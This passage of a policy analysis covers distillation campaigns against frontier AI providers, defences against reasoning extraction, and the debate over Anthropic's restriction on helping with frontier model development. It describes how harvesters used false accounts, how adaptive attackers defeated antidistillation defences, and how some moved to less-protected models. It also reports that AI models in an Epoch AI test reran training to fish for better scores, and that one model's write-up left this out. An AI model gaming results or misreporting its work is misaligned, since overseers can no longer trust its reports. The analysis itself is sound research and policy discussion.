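OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group had found it. This makes it more plausible that some of the 15,000 users had nothing to do with Moonshot.

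Anthropic's separate accusations against Moonshot make OpenAI's more plausible, but they are weaker corroboration than they appear because the two companies compete with Moonshot and share intelligence with each other. That is a reason to publish the evidence, or perhaps to show it to an independent auditor if publication would help future harvesters. A provider doesn't need this evidence to close the accounts, since it can ban 15,000 coordinated users without knowing who employs them, but sanctions against a named company require much more proof.

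### The joint advisory and China's reply

In a 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its malicious use on an industrial scale. Their recommendations include monitoring accounts more closely, sharing intelligence and, more controversially, altering the answers that suspected harvesters receive.

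The agencies' most far-reaching claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a great deal of data and gain little from it. To support the claim, the agencies would need to compare the finished models with versions trained without the harvested data, which only the companies could do directly.

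Some of the agencies' details are also odd. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and well after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that anyone can download and adapt, so learning from it requires no false account. The agencies also write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas according to Anthropic's report, Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus models. Both could be true, since Moonshot had other ways of collecting data.

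None of this casts much doubt on whether the campaigns happened, since several providers reported them separately. But it does suggest reading the advisory as an intelligence judgement rather than a measurement. The agencies fairly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a widely used, neutral technique. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026) had also called distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" that American laboratories were presenting as theft and a security threat. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July.

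The ministry's point about neutrality is correct, and American laboratories say the same. It is a good reply to anyone who calls distillation theft, but not to an accusation about stolen cards and thousands of false accounts. This is one advantage of defining the wrong by conduct. The ministry's other point, that the allegations lack a factual basis, is the relevant one, and the accusers could do more to answer it. The White House memorandum of April also described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals, and records could prove or disprove that conduct too.

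### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copy

The providers' two main worries, cheap competition and copies without safeguards, both depend on how much ability a harvester gains.

许 reports that Anthropic tested part of this in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8. A pretrained model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on full reasoning traces and 71.8% after training on summaries. The benchmark has 500 tasks drawn from real software projects, so the model solved about 43 more tasks and had roughly 30% fewer failures when trained on full traces.

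This is good evidence that hiding the traces makes copying less effective. It doesn't show how much distillation contributes overall, because both students learned from Claude. Measuring that would require the score of the same pretrained model after training on open data, or after reinforcement learning with no teacher. Even with the traces hidden, a student that learned only from summaries still solved more than seven tasks in ten.

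A real harvester's student would probably do somewhat worse than Anthropic's did, because Anthropic had clean traces from its own model, while harvesters collect partial and untidy ones. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. But a large laboratory would then train its student in other ways, and might end up with a much stronger model than either of Anthropic's.

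OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity, which it describes in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The teacher was a model of its Astra class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of one student learned from the teacher's work, one from summaries of the reasoning and the other from the full text. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. These are the percentages 日本時事新聞 reports for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens:

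| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full reasoning helped in every row, but reinforcement learning helped more. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained only on summaries by 29 points, while the student trained on full reasoning finished about 8 points ahead. Reinforcement learning may not account for all 29 points, because some of the benefit of the summaries may have appeared only after the extra training. Still, a laboratory that can do this training well can make up for much of what a provider hides.

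The advantage also depended on how long the students could reason. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on long reasoning traces scored 13.6%. Students that learn from long traces probably write long ones themselves and run out of tokens. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability transfers, and says it will test other students and training methods.

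Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures. If the claim is right, it supports the conduct view over a policy that looks only for dangerous topics, since a harvester could obtain much of that reasoning ability from harmless questions about code.

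### How much of a rival's progress comes from distillation

Ideas about what distillation can transfer have changed considerably. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and had gained little factual knowledge or problem-solving ability outside the tasks in their training data. Starting from a better base model helped more than further imitation did.

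That result is a warning about how to judge a copy, but it is a poor guide to harvesting in 2026 because the students were small and learned from ordinary chat answers without long reasoning traces. Modern harvesters collect worked solutions to programming tasks and can run the code to see which ones succeed. They may also start from strong base models. Even so, training on many answers doesn't guarantee a much better model. The Microsoft team's 14-billion-parameter student, described earlier, hardly improved after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts.

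Outside estimates of what distillation gives Chinese laboratories are qualitative. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists it alongside industrial espionage and efforts to close the gap in computing power, such as chip smuggling and domestic chip production. It adds that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Dmitri Alperovitch, writing in Just Security, considers distillation part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Both give it an important role, but neither presents it as the "core" of a strategy. As noted earlier, Nathan Lambert thinks it helps most at the start, when fine-tuning on traces first gets a model to reason.

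Anthropic has argued that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that observers are therefore wrong to cite those advances as proof that chip export controls have failed. It also points out that harvesting on this scale takes advanced chips. Anthropic supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But if a laboratory needs many chips and a skilled team to use harvested data, some of the credit for the finished model belongs to the chips and the team.

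Sokhansanj doubted the gains partly because Anthropic had attributed so few exchanges to DeepSeek in February. The September report weakens that argument. At the rate Anthropic measured in July, DeepSeek sent about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total attributed to it in February. But these later exchanges can't explain models that DeepSeek had already released, so they don't weaken his point about the earlier exchanges.

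The evidence is good enough to conclude that harvesting shortens the work of a capable laboratory, especially in coding and agentic tasks, but not to say by how many months or what share of a model's score comes from the teacher. Fraud is reason enough for a provider to close accounts, so this uncertainty hardly matters for that decision. It matters a great deal for any policy that would burden honest researchers to slow distillation, because nobody can yet say how much such a policy would slow it.

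### How well the defences work

If providers could stop harvesting by technical means, they would have less reason to restrict anyone else. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem. His company was also asking the government to act at the time.

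In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a more exact claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The methods include tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning and classifiers that block the attempts. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

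This is a large improvement if it lasts, but the estimate is Anthropic's own and covers only its own platform. It also concerns only hidden reasoning. Harvesters can still collect ordinary answers and summaries, so the copies don't necessarily lose 90 to 99% of what they would have learned. The estimate would also miss any extraction method that Anthropic fails to recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new measures.

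The starting quantity also matters. Suppose Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had averaged 8,000 tokens each, roughly the average for the open reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3. A 99% reduction would still leave the harvester about 12 billion tokens, which is slightly more than that whole dataset contains and enough to train on.

OpenAI has published results from a controlled test in which AI attackers tried to extract reasoning from its models. The attackers could adapt their approach to what they saw, but had only the information that an outside user would have. The average success rate for one type of attempt fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For a second type, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the defences changed between the two measurements, so it is hard to say which caused the drop.

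*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) explains why results like these need a clear description of the attacker. It describes an attacker by the number of requests they can send (Q), the number of different prompts they have (D), and what the provider's interface permits (P). An attacker with more requests than prompts can repeat a question until a useful answer comes back. Most published evaluations assume an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

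Libon and colleagues tested a defence called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's word choices in ways that should harm a student's training while keeping the teacher's answers usable. They used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a student with 3 billion, and training data from 5,231 school mathematics problems. In the original evaluation, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Libon and colleagues found that simply cleaning the collected text, which the provider can't prevent, recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the attacker could also send twice as many requests as there were prompts, the weaker settings of the defence lost nearly all their effect. With enough requests and one additional interface feature, which Anthropic has removed from its newer models, the student recovered almost completely at every setting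 that kept the teacher reasonably accurate.

They also propose a sensible minimum for Q. The defence makes answers worse for everyone, so an honest customer has to repeat some questions to get a correct answer. A fair test should allow the attacker at least as many attempts:

Q = D × the average number of attempts an honest user needs per prompt.

With this budget the student recovered most of its accuracy at the stronger settings, so the defence undermined itself by making repeated requests normal.

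Libon and colleagues studied a defence that distorts the answers, using small models and easy mathematics. Anthropic's main defences block requests and accounts, so the result doesn't show that the 90 to 99% estimate is wrong. But it does show how a defence can look strong against the attackers its designers had in mind and then fail against slightly better ones. Libon and colleagues warn that this can be worse than having no defence, because a false sense of security may replace the search for real protection. OpenAI's test handles this better because its attackers adapted, but six AI attackers may not match a laboratory with months to work on the problem. In one campaign Anthropic described, the harvester tried more than 12,000 variations before choosing the ones that worked.

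The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing harvesters' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Some honest developers have had to change their software because new protections at both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict how an application may edit the earlier part of a conversation. With OpenAI's newest models, an application that shortens old tool results can lose the model's later reasoning, and the developer then pays for the model to redo it. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products. A policy confined to harvesting still places some burden on researchers, even if it puts no subject off limits.

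### Harvesters who change provider

Stopping harvesting on one platform may only move it to another. Anthropic saw this happen with Zhipu, which wanted the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5 for its forthcoming GLM 5.3 model. When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its attempts, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American laboratory, expressly because, according to Anthropic, they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The other laboratory's model then became the main target, and Zhipu used Opus mostly to grade that model's answers.

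Anthropic's 90 to 99% therefore can't be taken as the reduction across the industry. Harvesters may now take some of what they stopped taking from Claude from GPT or Gemini, or from resellers' stored transcripts. They can also use an older model from the same provider if it is less protected. Anthropic warns that one company's efforts may fail if attackers can move to a less protected model, and it admits that the incentives are bad. Defences cost money and harvesters pay for what they use, so a provider that does nothing earns more in the short run.

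A harvester loses something when it has to learn from a weaker model. If Zhipu had to learn from Opus 4.6 because it couldn't learn from Fable 5, the defence partly worked. But the loss is small when another company sells a model about as strong as the blocked one, which will often be the case because the strongest providers' models are close in capability.

Providers have begun to cooperate. OpenAI shared what it learned about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum because other companies' models had the same weakness, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. Sharing signs of fraud helps because the same reseller networks often serve several laboratories. For example, some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. OpenAI now closes between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according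 to 日本時事新聞, and has urged other developers to agree on common enforcement standards with their partners.

Restricting research subjects instead would also be difficult because laboratories can easily change provider. If one assistant refuses to help with a training pipeline, a laboratory can ask another or run an open model, without using false accounts. Companies can agree fairly easily that stolen cards and fake identities are unacceptable, but they would find it much harder to agree on which machine-learning questions they should all decline to answer.

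## The case for restricting help with frontier model development

A provider that acts only against harvesting does nothing about customers who use its assistant to build models without training on its answers. Suppose a well-funded laboratory opens an account in its own name, pays its bills, and asks Claude to write the software that spreads a training run over ten thousand chips. The laboratory has committed no fraud, and it hasn't distilled Claude because it saves none of the answers as training data. Yet Claude may have brought a powerful new model closer. On another view, a provider should limit this help, because an assistant that speeds up the building of powerful models creates a risk whether or not anyone trains on what it writes.

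Anthropic adopted a version of this view in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Section 1.5 of the model's *System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard against "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). The safeguard covers work such as pretraining pipelines, which gather and filter the huge quantities of text that a model first learns from; distributed training infrastructure, which divides one training run among many chips and keeps it going when some of them fail; and accelerator design, which is the design of the chips themselves.

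### How this differs from stopping distillation

A distiller needs the assistant's answers as training data and can usually get them without mentioning machine learning. A laboratory that wants help with a pretraining pipeline has to ask about machine learning, but it may need only a few dozen conversations and doesn't have to keep the text. Defences against distillation therefore do little to prevent this kind of help. For example, Claude can still write a good data filter when its reasoning traces are hidden.

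In 2026, people often conflated distillation with frontier model development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch post, which said that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation would go to an older model but didn't mention frontier model development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* lists three triggers (biology, cybersecurity and frontier model development) and omits distillation, though the system card includes both.

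Anthropic encouraged the confusion between its safeguards on distillation and frontier development by introducing them in the same release and justifying the second partly by its ban on competing models. A later heading in the system card calls the original version of the frontier development safeguard "our competitive use safeguards". Some companies, including Alibaba, were also both distilling models and developing frontier ones. Critics had their own reasons for treating Anthropic's actions as one policy. Interconnects presents its accusations against Chinese distillers and the new safeguard as signs of hostility first to China, then to open-weight models, and now to open research.

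The harvesting campaigns are a good reason to close false accounts, but not to turn away an honest laboratory with a question about data filtering.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic restricts help with frontier model development partly to enforce its ban on competing models. By itself, the ban holds back only the customers who honour it. Enforcing it with classifiers, Anthropic says, "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

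This argument is sound but incomplete, because the ban depends on what the customer is building, while the classifier detects the subject of the request. A university that spreads the training of a weather model over a cluster may use the restricted techniques without competing with anyone. Conversely, a rival breaks the terms if it has Claude design its chat app, even though that work doesn't involve the restricted subject.

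Anthropic's other reason is safety. It worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe these risks are. The concern about safeguards doesn't apply to a developer whose safeguards match Anthropic's, but section 1.5 makes no exception for one. The concern about overall pace also applies to Anthropic's own researchers, who use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic can answer that it at least knows what safeguards its own models will have, but its researchers could still speed up AI development.

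Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors, whatever its mix of commercial and safety motives. Interconnects says the policy looks much more like protection of a market position than a safety measure. Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic may refuse, since a company can usually decline to help its rivals, but the motive still affects where the line should go. A commercial restriction should cover rivals, including small ones, while a safety restriction should target the most powerful models and the weakest safeguards. There would be little safety reason to restrict a start-up training a model far behind the frontier.

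The first version of section 1.5 had a more direct premise, which Interconnects quotes as "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic rewrote the section two days after the release because the original safeguard had weakened answers without users being told. The rewrite dropped this premise, and the changelog doesn't explain why. That is unfortunate, because the premise explained why a restriction that Anthropic had previously left to its contract now needed a classifier.

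Anthropic also reports in the same document that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Neither finding contradicts the missing sentence, since a model could speed up research by a third and still fall well short of both thresholds. But both findings are also consistent with a model that helps research somewhat, though not enough to justify a restriction.

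### How much the help is worth

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, measures how AI agents are changing the company's own research. It tracks how much researchers use agents, where their time goes, and outputs such as experiments and code changes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

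Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, an expense OpenAI probably wouldn't accept if the help were worthless.

These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they still have to check the results. If half the time in a project is spent waiting for training runs to finish, an agent that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

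That makes the choice of experiments important, because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill separately from coding. They wrote eight open-ended tasks meant to represent frontier AI research, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is

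compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach it.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's chip time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

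This is the best evidence for the restriction. If good choices multiply the value of chips, an assistant that makes good choices is most useful to an ambitious laboratory with too few chips, which describes several of the companies Anthropic worries about. An assistant could also make up part of the shortfall when a government restricts a country's chip supply.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the evidence has limits. Their tasks fit on one chip and return a clear score within minutes, while frontier work often does neither. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two earlier Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of the final result, ignoring chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

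Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. But the human experts' submissions contained none either. Most experts combined known methods, as the better models did.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of invention by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to develop a new post-training method. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

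Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for its slower training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper did better but still fell short of the original result.

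Owen and Bye reasonably conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but Anthropic's safeguard concerns whether Claude can help a capable laboratory's scientists, not whether it can replace them. Such a laboratory already has ideas and needs help implementing them, watching the runs and tuning the settings, which is the work that agents now do best. The misleading write-ups reduce the benefit because staff must check everything, but a large laboratory has the resources to do that.

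So the help matters, at least for teams that already know what they are doing. The stronger claim, that models might drive their own improvement, depends on a further condition. Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each point on a general index of AI capability raises research effort by more than 0.154 in logarithmic terms. Cunningham's team estimated about 0.09 from reported gains, which is too low. Better choice of experiments adds a second effect. Its multiplier has doubled every 4.6 index points, so each point makes experimental compute more productive by

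ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151.

With both effects, progress would sustain itself under most of the team's assumptions, provided AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A company whose agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks cannot yet do without human researchers. But agents are improving fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

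The safeguard withholds only part of the value of the help, because a user whose request triggers it can still use Claude Opus. When Fable 5 came out, the available Opus model was Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 on TasteVal. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, scored about 1.7. Both scores are very uncertain, but they differ by about a factor of two, or roughly three months of progress at the recent rate. A three-month delay might be worth having, but it is a much smaller benefit than keeping AI research help away from careless developers altogether.

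### Where the subject begins and ends

Anthropic says its classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development, and its three examples suggest that it means very large projects. But the subject of a request is usually easier to identify than its scale. For example, a student who trains a model across eight GPUs is also using distributed training.

Small-scale pretraining shows why the line is hard to draw. Jaffe and Sherburn published a sample task that they left out of their test. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion, drawn from raw web pages in nine languages, and train a model of 33.5 million parameters on them. The model is small enough that a graduate student could do the exercise on one chip. Data teams at frontier laboratories also do this work, because they test data filters on small models before they pay for a large run. If Claude finds a better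 way to clean Zulu web pages, a Zulu-language project and a frontier laboratory can both use it.

Optimising GPU inference, which means making a finished model run faster, can also speed up training, because reinforcement learning takes enormous numbers of answers from the model being trained. Most people who ask for this help want a smaller bill. The document-conversion team needed cheap inference for its model to be worth using. But the same few hundred lines of GPU code serve both purposes. They are also relevant to accelerator design, since chip designers study which operations take up most of a model's running time. OpenAI's 25% success rate suggests that assistants are still weak at this work, so for now a restriction would take little away from either use.

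Anthropic's safety reason works against restricting help with interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. If the worry is that other developers lack good safeguards, it is odd to refuse to help them look inside their models. But running these tools on a large model takes much of the same engineering as training one, because the model's internal activity is spread over many chips. The findings can also help a developer build a stronger model. For example, researchers study traits such as honesty with steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Anthropic listed steering vectors among the means by which its original safeguard would make Claude less effective, and a technique that can weaken a model on purpose might well help someone improve one.

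Anthropic's examples omit post-training methods, which is hard to explain if the aim is to avoid speeding up rivals. OpenAI's security experiment showed how much a light round of reinforcement learning can add, and few changes to a pretraining pipeline would help as quickly. But a restriction on post-training would affect nearly everyone who adapts an open model, including the document converter and the safety group in cases (c) and (d). Anthropic may have decided that this was too much research to block. Fable 5 completed an entire post-training project for Epoch AI, so unless Epoch AI had special access, the classifier let at least some of this work through.

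A line based on scale would be better than one based on subject. Code that recovers from failures across thousands of machines has few uses outside very large training runs, while a filter for web text has many. An assistant working as a coding agent can often see the whole project, including how many chips the code is meant to run on, so it has more evidence of scale than a single chat message would give it. A determined laboratory could still remove those details, ask for the pieces separately, or develop a method at small scale with Claude's help and enlarge it alone. A scale rule would miss some of that, but it would leave students and most universities free to work.

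To release Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic gave its classifiers wide coverage at launch and left improvements in precision for later. This made doubtful requests more likely to be restricted.

### Later models and other providers

It is unclear how much of the safeguard Anthropic's newer models keep. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes safeguards in domains "such as biology and cybersecurity" and does not name AI development. But the summary for Fable 5 used almost the same words, and that model did restrict help with frontier development.

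TasteVal gives a hint of what any remaining restriction covers. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both refused one of its eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret and don't explain the refusals, which may have nothing to do with frontier development. At least one task concerns defending models against adversarial prompts, which could trigger other safeguards. Both models worked on the other seven tasks, so any restriction still in force allows a lot of small-scale research design. However, the models wrote none of the experiment code, and questions about infrastructure would come up in that work. The test gives no such hint about Fable 5.2, which was not among its leading models.

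Under Anthropic's June rule, restricted requests in its apps would fall back to the most recent Opus model. If that rule still applies, a restricted question to Fable 5.1 would now go to Opus 5.5, which did better than Fable 5.1 at choosing experiments. Unless Opus 5.5 is also restricted, the fallback would not reduce the help users get by that measure.

The published terms of OpenAI and Google contain no direct equivalent. Whether their bans on competing models apply depends on the customer's product, and neither company's terms single out distributed training or chip design. Both companies track automated AI research as a dangerous ability in their safety frameworks, but those frameworks govern how they assess and release their own models. A company could follow such a framework and still answer every customer's question about pretraining. In TasteVal, at least, Jaffe and Sherburn report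 refusals only from the two Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted all eight tasks.

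## The case for leaving AI research unrestricted

Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users whenever its frontier-development safeguard takes effect. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop "this category of refusals entirely".

On this third view, an assistant should help someone train a model as readily as it helps someone build a website. If a customer copies unfairly, the provider can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but it should not enforce its rules through the assistant. People who want to act only against harvesting would close the same accounts, but they would also let the provider block suspicious requests and alter the assistant's responses.

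Few critics hold this view in its pure form. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, was among the harshest critics of Anthropic's safeguard, but he also asked why Anthropic hadn't used an ordinary, visible classifier for AI research. Some of the critics' arguments support a more limited conclusion than Willison's, so this section considers them one at a time.

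### The word "attack"

Lambert's essay *The distillation panic*, also in Interconnects, is mostly about language. He expects the phrase "distillation attack" to make people associate all distillation with the behaviour of a few Chinese laboratories. He has seen a similar distinction lost with "open models", which nearly everyone now uses for both open-source and open-weight models, although specialists distinguish the two. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its training data and code may stay private. If "distillation" comes to suggest crime, people who know little about it may write laws against a standard research method. Lambert would rather call the misconduct hacking, jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving what its developer meant to withhold) or use of false identities.

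He was already worried about a bill in Congress, an executive order and congressional scrutiny of American companies that build on Chinese models. He feared legal uncertainty and paperwork that small contributors couldn't manage, though he didn't expect an outright ban on open models. He thought Western academics and small companies would lose the most, since replacing the Chinese models would take at least six months. That hasn't happened so far. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

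Lambert is right about the word, but a provider could accept his whole argument and keep all its safeguards. He wants providers to stop people from extracting hidden reasoning, which is close to the case for acting only against harvesting. His argument also doesn't apply to help with frontier model development, which doesn't have to involve distillation.

He has a more practical point about chains of synthetic data, such as a new model trained on text from the GPT-taught document converter. A law that penalised models "distilled from GPT" would have to define where in the chain a model stops counting as distilled. A rule for GPT's own customers avoids the problem, because it depends only on whether the converter's developer had permission. The difficulty of definition is therefore a good reason not to punish finished models or the companies that build on them, but it does little to justify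 taking no action against customers' accounts.

Lambert does disagree with the providers about customers who hide nothing. If Chinese laboratories are only paying for ordinary answers in breach of the terms, he has little sympathy for providers who want governments to act. Given Anthropic's September evidence of stolen cards and false names, this exception excludes most of the large campaigns, but it would cover the document-conversion team.

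### Who gets the best model

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic's own researchers could use its best model for frontier research while the company withheld the same help from everyone else. He argued that this would widen the gap between the leading laboratory and the rest.

Willison (2026) quotes Howard's alternative proposal for slowing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote. He would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down, but he argued that a company that wants a slowdown should restrict itself first.

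The proposal wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose laboratory A has the best model and laboratory B is three months behind. B may use A's model for its research and A may not, so if the model helps, B overtakes A and the frontier advances. The rule then binds B, A may use B's model, and the two alternate in the lead. This would probably keep the laboratories closer together, which is what Howard cares about most. Whether it would also slow them down depends on how much a leader loses by going back to its second-best model.

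It would also be hard to say which laboratory has to abstain. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general capability index. Rankings also leave out models that outsiders cannot test, so a laboratory could escape the rule by never releasing its best model, which would concentrate power further.

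Howard's objection holds despite these problems with his remedy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) first looks for good reasons for Anthropic's policy but ends up agreeing with him, calling the policy a "pulling up of the ladder". If Fable-class models speed up AI development, withholding that help makes it harder for other laboratories, academics and open-source developers to catch up. The post also expresses unease that a small group at one company could put AI research on the same list as bioterrorism and cyberattacks overnight.

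How much this matters depends on how useful the models are for research. By the rough estimate given earlier, a researcher who falls back from Fable to Opus loses about three months of progress in choosing experiments. A university can tolerate that. The loss is more serious if each model helps to build the next, because the advantage may then compound. But Anthropic's safety worry is also most serious in that case. Someone who thinks the models add little to AI research should find both the safeguard and the complaint about power fairly unimportant.

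### The risk of spreading it

The main reply to Howard is that wider access also reaches developers with weak safeguards. An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model after release, and users can train its refusals away. In cybersecurity, for example, Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. By the end of October, after several severe vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026) was publicly reconsidering his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

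GLM 5.3 is a slightly awkward example for defenders of a topic restriction, though, because Zhipu tried to harvest Claude's cyber abilities for that model, and rules against harvesting already cover such attempts.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson gave another reason, which was not in the original system card. The spokesperson said that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the company didn't want Claude to erode this lead by, for example, optimising an adversary's chips. This is a sensible reason to restrict chip design and low-level chip software for certain customers, but it applies much less to filtering web text and not at all to an American university.

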